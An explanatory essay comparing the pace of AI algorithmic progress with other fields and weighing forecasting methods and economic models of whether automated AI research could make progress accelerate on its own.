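Hilbert and López found that the world's computing capacity grew 58% a year, but that figure does not belong in this table because capacity also grows when people buy more computers. In AI, the closest counterpart to capacity growth is the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which has been about 4.2× a year, not counting improvements in algorithms.

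The AI row covers less than two years, and other technologies have had similar bursts. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to about $8,000 four years later, a fall of more than 5× a year. It then took over ten years to reach about $500, a fall of 1.3× a year. AI results are getting cheaper unusually fast, but computing has kept up its slower pace for more than sixty years.

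### Algorithms outside AI

Prices reflect hardware, wages and profit margins as well as methods, so comparing AI algorithms with other algorithms is a fairer test. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, gives enough detail to calculate yearly improvement factors for several problems.

One example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs compete at this on the same or similar hardware. Grace's summary gives an improvement of 5 to 15% a year, but her tables show more: the time needed for industrial and hand-made problems fell by 19% a year between 2007 and 2011, a speedup of about 1.2× a year.

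Chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Grace attributes roughly half of this gain to hardware. Doubling the hardware adds some 30 to 60 points, so the remaining gain of roughly 25 points a year equals what hardware improving 1.3× to 1.8× a year would add.

Progress was faster in mixed integer programming, which companies use to plan production when some quantities must be whole numbers. Some of its algorithms roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. In simulations of magnetic materials, better algorithms brought a ten-million-fold gain between 1970 and 1995, or 1.9× a year. Grace warns that people singled out both examples because progress had been so fast.

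Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this problem by taking their examples from textbooks. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each giving exact solutions to one problem. For each family, they compared how the worst-case number of steps grows with the problem's size, n.

Suppose a program has to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first published method, from 1977, takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982, a newer method could do it in about n steps. That is a million times fewer steps for a list of a thousand numbers, and a trillion times fewer for a list of a million. The rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the problem, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on training compute.

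Just under half of the algorithm families had barely improved, even for large problems, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year (over 11-fold), typically because someone had replaced a very slow first method. The share that improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems of size one thousand, 30% for one million and 43% for one billion.

Counting steps can exaggerate progress if the newer method has a large fixed overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and accounting for the overhead made almost no difference. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, is an important exception, because the methods that are fastest in theory have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses them.

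| Algorithms | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median textbook family, size one thousand | since 1940 | 1.06× |
| Median textbook family, size one million | since 1940 | 1.15× |
| Median textbook family, size one billion | since 1940 | 1.28× |
| SAT | 2007–2011 | 1.2× |
| Chess | four decades to 2013 | 1.3–1.8× |
| Simulation of magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 1.9× |
| Mixed integer programming | 1991–2007 | about 2× |
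| Image recognition (AlexNet's accuracy) | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Language models, pre-training | 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Language models, data held fixed | since about 2018 | 1.3–1.6× |

People pay attention to AI because it has progressed so quickly, so it should be compared with the fastest-improving fields as well as with the median. Image recognition improved no faster than several other fields. Language models improved faster, at 3× a year, but that figure includes the benefits of better data and larger training runs. With data held fixed, their learning algorithms have improved at about the same pace as chess programs. AI's algorithmic progress is clearly exceptional only when those benefits are included.

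The history of other algorithms is also a reason not to assume steady progress. Grace found that progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps. These findings are compatible, because a program such as a chess engine combines many methods and its makers can keep tuning it between breakthroughs. But Sherry and Thompson also found that progress slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

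### Constant growth and Wright's law

The simplest description of a long trend is that cost changes by the same percentage every year:

cost = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here t is the number of years and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. Moore's law has this form, with performance in place of cost.

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time. According to Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output reduces the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20% and a factory has made 100 units, its unit cost falls by 20% by the time it has made 200, and by another 20% by the time it has made 400. If cumulative output doubles every year, unit cost falls by 20% a year, which is a constant exponential decline. If the factory instead makes a steady 100 units a year, the first 20% fall takes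 one year, the second takes two and the third takes four.

Production of most successful technologies grows exponentially, so the two laws usually make similar predictions. Farmer and Lafond report that the laws roughly tied for first in an earlier comparison of forecasting methods.

If AI training compute stopped growing exponentially, a law based on time would predict that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, while a version of Wright's law that uses training compute as its measure of output would predict an immediate slowdown. Compute has grown almost without interruption since 2012, so the data can't distinguish between the two. The MIT team's finding that the largest gains depend on scale favours something closer to Wright's law.

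### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Growth often slows as a technology approaches a limit, which produces an S-shaped curve. The usual formula is the logistic:

value = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

M is the midpoint, when absolute growth is fastest, and W sets how long the rise takes. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, so the curve is practically an ordinary exponential. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two S-curves that start at the same value and rate.

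| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |

After five years the lower S-curve is only 3% below the exponential. METR's intervals for the time horizons of leading models often extend to about twice the central estimate. With that much uncertainty, the difference would not be detectable until about year 10, when the lower curve has already reached its midpoint, and the higher S-curve would still be indistinguishable from endless growth. LessWrong's *technological forecasting* correctly adds that all real exponentials eventually stop, but this does not indicate when.

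Fitting an S-curve to early data does not reliably show where growth will level off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that standard methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, even when the data cover 30% of the rise. The paper studies how widely people adopt technologies rather than how well the technologies perform, but estimating a distant ceiling poses the same difficulty in both cases. Wagenvoort's improved method, developed using 120 historical cases, still gives a 90% interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year for the world's solar output in 2050, a 36-fold range.

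AI researchers have mistaken a temporary slowdown for a lasting limit before. Grace reported in 2013 that gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning were diminishing steeply. She quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability. The speech researcher Roger Moore believed that error rates in transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20 to 50%. But in 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of about 5% on a standard set of telephone conversations. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, now warns that her findings stop in 2013 and that progress in machine learning sped up afterwards.

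### Successive S-curves and accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over before the old one levels off. He also argues that each new curve is steeper than the last, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and extends it back to the Big Bang and forward to a "singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

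A series of S-curves need not produce exponential growth. Suppose each new AI method raises efficiency tenfold and then stops improving. If a new method arrives every two years, efficiency grows by 3.2× a year on average, compared with 1.8× if one arrives every four years. If the first interval is four years and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before, infinitely many methods would arrive within 20 years. Growth therefore depends on when the next method arrives, which can't be predicted from the current method's curve.

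Recent AI progress looks somewhat like a series of overlapping curves, with reasoning models improving faster than the older kind of model, but two curves are far too few to establish a law.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over such forecasts are mostly philosophical. They identify three questions that any forecast of a transformation by AI must answer: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. Technical knowledge of today's systems does not settle any of them.

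Forecasts based on opposite kinds of curve have failed. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction doubled at regular intervals, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. A century later Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92%. Modis had presented his figure as a rough illustration, but it was too low, as one would expect from Wagenvoort's results.

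Fisher and Severini are right that people often choose between an exponential and an S-curve based on their view of history rather than the data. But they go too far in treating the whole dispute as beyond evidence. Researchers can check forecasts for the next few years and measure how well a forecasting method has worked on other technologies.

### How accurate trend forecasts have been

Farmer and Lafond did this by putting themselves in the position of a forecaster at earlier dates. They used only the cost data available at each date, projected the trend forward, and compared the result with what happened. Their model is a random walk with drift:

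yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose effect is permanent. Suppose costs usually fall by 10% a year but fall by 30% this year. Under the random walk, they should fall by about 10% next year from the new, lower level, whereas under a fixed trend line they should return to the old line. Permanent shocks seem right for AI, since developers keep the benefit of reasoning models the following year.

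The shocks add up, so forecasts become less accurate the further they go. It follows from the simplest version of the model that the typical error, in logarithms, is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back.

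The table assumes that a typical shock makes a year's gain too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. This is a guess, but not an excessive one for AI, because METR's estimates of the yearly growth in time horizons differ by more than that depending on the starting year.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 3 yearly changes | Typical error with 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 2.7× | 2.1× |
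| 5 | 4.4× | 2.8× |
| 10 | 14× | 4.8× |

When Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts for the 53 technologies, they found that the errors fitted a common distribution after adjusting for each technology's record and volatility. They also had to allow for the tendency of one unusually good year to lead to another, which makes errors grow faster than in the table. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless. Expert judgment was not obviously better. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

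These results support extending a trend if the forecast includes the range of error. Solar module prices had fallen for more than half a century, yet Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their tests covered unit costs, though, and nobody has shown that forecast errors for AI capability scores follow the same distribution.

### A forecast that AI would peak in 2024

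Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied successive S-curves to AI itself. They added three logistic curves together to fit the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023:

N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave has a size, a midpoint and a duration. The fitted midpoints are about 1957, 1993 and 2024, and the third wave is by far the largest, at 1,665 systems. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest in about 2024 and that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A similar fit to the number of AI papers gave almost the same dates.

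Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizons have shown any sign of slowing since then. But this does not refute the forecast, because an S-curve is almost straight near its midpoint. With the fitted values, the number of new systems per year in the autumn of 2026 would be only about 7% below its peak, and in 2030 about a third below it, so a clear test is still several years away.

There are better reasons to doubt the forecast. It counts systems and papers, which measure activity. If one general model replaces twenty specialised ones, the count of notable systems may fall as AI becomes stronger and more general. The method also gives some odd results, such as placing the midpoint for papers on language in early 2022, months before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off a rush of research on language models.

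The close fit is not much evidence for the theory either, because a formula with very different implications for the future fits the past almost as well. Three S-curves explained 99.96% of the variation in the number of systems. A formula that physicists devised for financial bubbles, in which growth typically accelerates towards a critical date, explained 99.95%. Jin and colleagues show convincingly that AI has come in waves, but not that they can tell when the current one will end.

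### How far the AI series can be extended

Reasonable projections of METR's time horizon diverge quickly. The horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every 196 days, as it has on average since 2019, it will reach about 160 hours, or four working weeks, in February 2028. If it doubles every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period from 2024, it will reach about 3,500 hours by then, or nearly two years of full-time work. After five years, the two projections would differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

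The eleven-year series on algorithmic efficiency in language models stops in 2023, and the newer estimates cover only two or three years. By the error formula, a forecast based only on those two or three years would depend mainly on an uncertain trend from about 2029 onwards. For 2031, a range of one typical error either way would span a factor of about 20, and even if the model were right, the outcome would fall outside that range about one time in three. Uncertainty in measuring efficiency would widen the range further.

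All of these trends also come from a period in which training compute grew rapidly. If compute keeps growing, a reasonable central forecast for the next year or two is that the trends will continue at roughly their recent rates. For five years ahead, the series support a forecast only as a wide range. They are too short to support any numerical forecast for 2040, whether of a singularity or a plateau.

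## Does each further improvement take more research, and would automating that research change the trend?

Steady progress in algorithms can depend on rising research effort. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If algorithms improve at a constant rate while the number of people working on them more than doubles every year, each improvement takes more work than the one before. Progress would then slow if staff numbers stopped growing.

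### The research equation

Economists describe this with an equation from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is research effort, which can mean the number of researchers or a wider measure that includes their computers. The constant δ only sets the units.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better. If β were 0, a team of constant size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage falls as efficiency rises.

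Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

This rate stays constant only if growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so that λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

λ/β = g_A / g_R

The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort grows at a constant rate, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, so yearly growth rates are enough to calculate the returns. For example, if efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year while research effort doubles, the returns are ln(2.8)/ln(2), or about 1.5. If efficiency only doubles, the returns are 1.

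Even with returns of 1.5, the trend would not continue if research effort stopped growing. If λ is 1 (so β is 2/3) and the company keeps its research team at its present size, efficiency would rise about 9-fold over the next five years and 22-fold over ten. If research effort instead kept doubling every year, efficiency would rise 172-fold in five years and almost 30,000-fold in ten.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

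In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in almost every area they studied. They compared the growth of chip density, crop yields and other outcomes with the number of researchers working on each. Chip density kept up with Moore's law for four decades, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

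AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

The returns to research can be high even in a field where ideas have become much harder to find. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. The returns were therefore about 5, meaning that density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Bloom and colleagues' result shows that β is above zero, but the argument about automated research depends on whether β is smaller than λ.

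Tadepalli collected several published estimates of the returns to software research. The chess figure is from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and the other two are from Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Field | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1.

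### What changes when AI does the research

So far, people have supplied most of the research effort, and better algorithms do not create more people. But if AI could do all of the research as well as people can, a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips whenever it doubled their efficiency. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to the equation. With a fixed amount of compute, C, research effort becomes C × A, and so:

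dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, that is, if returns are above 1. In that case, a doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, which then produces more than one further doubling of efficiency. Progress speeds up even though the company has bought no chips and hired nobody.

With λ at 1 and returns of 1.5, the growth rate would double each time efficiency rose 8-fold. With returns of 0.8, it would halve each time efficiency rose 16-fold, so automation would give a burst of progress that gradually faded.

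If λ stays above β, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally, and expects something to prevent it. He also shows that the infinity depends on the form of the equation. If dA/dt were A × log(A), for example, growth would eventually outpace any exponential, but A would be finite at every date. He adds that the equation describes a growing supply of AI labour, not AI that becomes more intelligent.

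### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects that the simple equation allows enough weak researchers to replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all needed to some degree. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much useful work AI does on them per unit of computing.

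Only making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does would leave people as the bottleneck. In the extreme case where no task can make up for a shortage of another, if AI can do half of the tasks, moving all the human staff to the other half at most doubles research output, however cheap the AI becomes. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that when AI improves slightly at the tasks it already does, research speeds up in proportion to machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of spending, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 2%.

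Improving capability alone would not work either, because the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks and its total supply of AI labour would not grow.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_α is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and is 0 if this is impossible. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from the GATE model.

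Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers g_α from METR's time horizons. He used the distribution of human working time across METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He assumes that the horizon doubles every 131 days and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He counts only the software share because training compute would stop growing in a company with a fixed supply of chips.

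He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range that reflects the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability that it will happen, because the data are too poor and too old to give a precise estimate. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations.

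The capability estimate of 3.45 may be too high. The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli included tasks of one hour or more, each doubling of the horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. The horizon may also grow more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's records of its own research are consistent with it doubling about every seven months, which alone would lower the returns to 2.1. Both changes together would lower them to about 0.8, making capability a bottleneck too.

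### The effect of the efficiency rate

The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

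His central rate, about 2.5-fold a year, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running models, which is closest to what he wants to measure. The other half is split equally among the estimates for pre-training, for image recognition, and for the part of the MIT reconstruction that does not depend on scale. The last estimate is only 2.6-fold over eleven years, and leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26.

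The table shows the returns implied by this average and by other disputed rates of algorithmic progress. In the middle column, research effort includes only staff, as in Tadepalli's central estimate. In the last column, it also includes the computing used for experiments, so research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Returns, staff only | Returns, staff and experiments |
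|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (training data and model size fixed) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (Tadepalli's average) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3× (pre-training, 2012–2023) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6× (capability scores, 2023–2025) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Most of these rates are for training, whereas the supply of automated researchers depends on the cost of running them. The rates also cover different periods from the staff figures, as Tadepalli acknowledges in his own calculation. Still, the table shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as progress. The efficiency condition is probably met if better data and post-training count and automated researchers could keep supplying them, but probably not if only the learning algorithms count.

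Tadepalli calculates that a regulator could prevent an acceleration by lowering the efficiency returns by about 6%. That figure holds for his central estimate, but the interval around the estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so no regulator could know whether 6% would be enough or whether any reduction was necessary.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the present strength of the feedback without assuming that AI can do all of the research. They multiply three quantities, and progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

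returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

They take the returns to research to be 1, because efficiency and research effort both triple every year. For the response of capability to efficiency, they use Epoch's index, which rises about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, a 4.5-point rise would nearly double research effort, which would be enough to double efficiency again with returns of 1.

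Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort each point adds, so they estimate it from what Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers put their productivity gain from Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

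The threshold depends on how fast efficiency grows, the same disputed rate that Tadepalli's result depends on. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year instead of tripling, while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 9%, which equals the estimated feedback. At 10-fold a year, it would fall to about 7%. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply feedback of only about 4% a point, which is below the threshold at any of these rates. The feedback is therefore probably still below the threshold, though the size of the gap is too uncertain to rely on.

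Crossing the threshold might also lead only to a growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose training costs are split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost would fall by just under half, and further improvements to that process would save almost nothing.

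### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check it. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these self-reported figures:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared research decisions made by Claude with those made by people. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
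- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Programmers can write eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas. OpenAI's figure is an increase in spending, which suggests that it finds the models very useful. The increase also means that research effort has been growing faster than staff numbers, so if efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the returns to research are lower than they appear.

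Epoch AI, an outside research group, examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code representing a very high level of effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests a real increase in how much some programmers get done, but the data cover one software project, and writing software is only part of AI research.

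Progress has sped up much less than code output has. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the pace of capability gains had roughly doubled since October 2025. A fourfold increase in research effort would have about this effect if λ were 0.5, though it is equally possible that the engineers overestimated their gains. Either way, the speedup need not sustain itself, because if research effort rises fourfold once and then grows at its old rate, the pace of progress will eventually return to its old rate too.

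Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated. These categories are close to the task list that Tadepalli needed to measure capability directly, but the company has published only the overall shares.

### Experiments need computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Even with a million automated researchers producing excellent ideas, an AI company could still have to wait for chips to test them.

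Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this shift is, and a value above 1 means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

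Counting all research compute gave an estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. Adjusting for the larger experiments that larger models need gave −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

These estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is above 1, automated research accelerates under the same condition as before, which is that returns are above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, it accelerates only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. But if improvements did become easier to find, a human team of constant size would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

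They had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it was constant, but if it changed, both results could be wrong. This is especially true of the −0.10, because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed. These results can't settle whether experiments are a bottleneck.

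In the intermediate case, an elasticity of exactly 1, acceleration would be self-sustaining only if returns exceeded 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Tadepalli quotes an estimate that compute takes about two thirds of this spending, so labour's share is one third and the threshold is 3. None of the rates in the table of returns reaches it, and even 10-fold a year gives only 2. The need for experiments could therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration without setting an absolute limit on progress. But the calculation treats better AI only as a larger number of researchers. AI that was better than people at choosing experiments, or at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, would need less computing for each discovery.

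Training compute could be another limit if many algorithmic gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000 no matter how good the algorithms become, because there is too little compute to use them.

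They also argue that history may be misleading, because companies were buying more compute every year and so had a strong incentive to look for methods that work best at large scales. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

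### Can a million researchers share the work?

The research equation also assumes that λ is the same for a team of any size. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would always make progress 1,000 times as fast. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one change before they can design the next.

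Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a company can use at once. The limit rises as people invent better ways to divide work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If it rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates but takes longer to do so. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case holds.

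Automated researchers can all start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain from replacing human teams with them. But copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI agents shared notes while rewriting a software library in another programming language. Two of them started from the same version, chose the same next feature and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart. Both noticed the duplication, but it happened again.

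One case cannot show how common duplication is. METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, which Cunningham and colleagues report, gives better evidence of what extra spending on agents achieves. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. This was one narrow task, and better agents may get further, but in mid-2026 running agents with more computing could not yet replace a steady supply of human ideas.

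Each step of a training run needs the result of the step before it, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't make each run arbitrarily short. Ord argues that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI therefore matters as much as the size of the improvement. If designing, training and testing a new model always took at least three months, there could be at most four generations a year, and efficiency could not become infinite on a fixed date the way it does in the equation. Infinite efficiency would require ever-shorter generations, and Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when companies can no longer shorten them.

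## How does the trend fit into a long-run model of economic growth?

Better algorithms could transform AI research but do little for the rest of the economy, which also depends on people building houses, growing food and looking after patients. To work out how much algorithms matter for total output, economists need a model that explicitly includes them alongside workers and machines, such as Growiec's hardware–software framework.

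### Hardware and software as inputs

Most growth models divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. Growiec and colleagues instead divide them into hardware, which performs physical action, and software, which supplies instructions. People and machines can provide both. In a bakery, a baker's arms or an electric mixer can knead the dough, and the recipe can come from the baker's memory or from a program that controls the equipment. The production function is

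output = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The term before the comma is hardware and the term after it is software.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of workers |
| ζ | Physical labour per worker |
| K | Physical capital, including computers and robots |
| A | Technological knowledge, which both people and machines can use |
| h | Average skill of workers |
| χ | Share of physical capital that consists of compute |
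| ψ | How well digital software performs the tasks that A describes |

Human thinking (hN) grows with the number of workers, while digital software (ψχK) grows with the stock of computers, because a program costs almost nothing to copy onto a new machine.

The model represents progress in AI algorithms as growth in ψ. Growiec and colleagues call ψ the "algorithmic skill level" and give it a maximum, set by the best possible code for each task. Growiec and Prettner call it "algorithmic efficiency" in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The two names describe different properties, so ψ combines strength, generality and efficiency in one number. No indicator or efficiency estimate published so far measures ψ.

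In the function F, hardware and software are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. A bakery with one oven can keep improving its recipes and schedule, but the oven still limits how much bread it can bake in a day.

### From farming to the digital economy

The scarcest input changes as the economy develops.

| Stage | What is new | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
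| Pre-industrial | — | Physical labour and land |
| Industrial, from about 1800 | Machines with their own source of power | Capital at first, then human thinking |
| Digital, from about 1980 | Computers that run software | Digital software at first, then compute |

Before the Industrial Revolution, K was little more than land, and χ was zero. Output per worker had a ceiling because, however much people knew, they had only human muscle and a fixed area of land to work with. Steam engines and later machines removed that ceiling. As machines multiplied faster than people could direct them, thinking became scarce, which raised the demand for education and pushed up wages. Computers then began to do some of the thinking.

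In the framework of Growiec (2025), *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, income at each of these stages flows disproportionately to whichever input is scarce. In the digital era, the scarce input is first digital software, then compute and robots once machines can do all essential work. The framework describes what follows each technological revolution but does not explain why the revolution happened.

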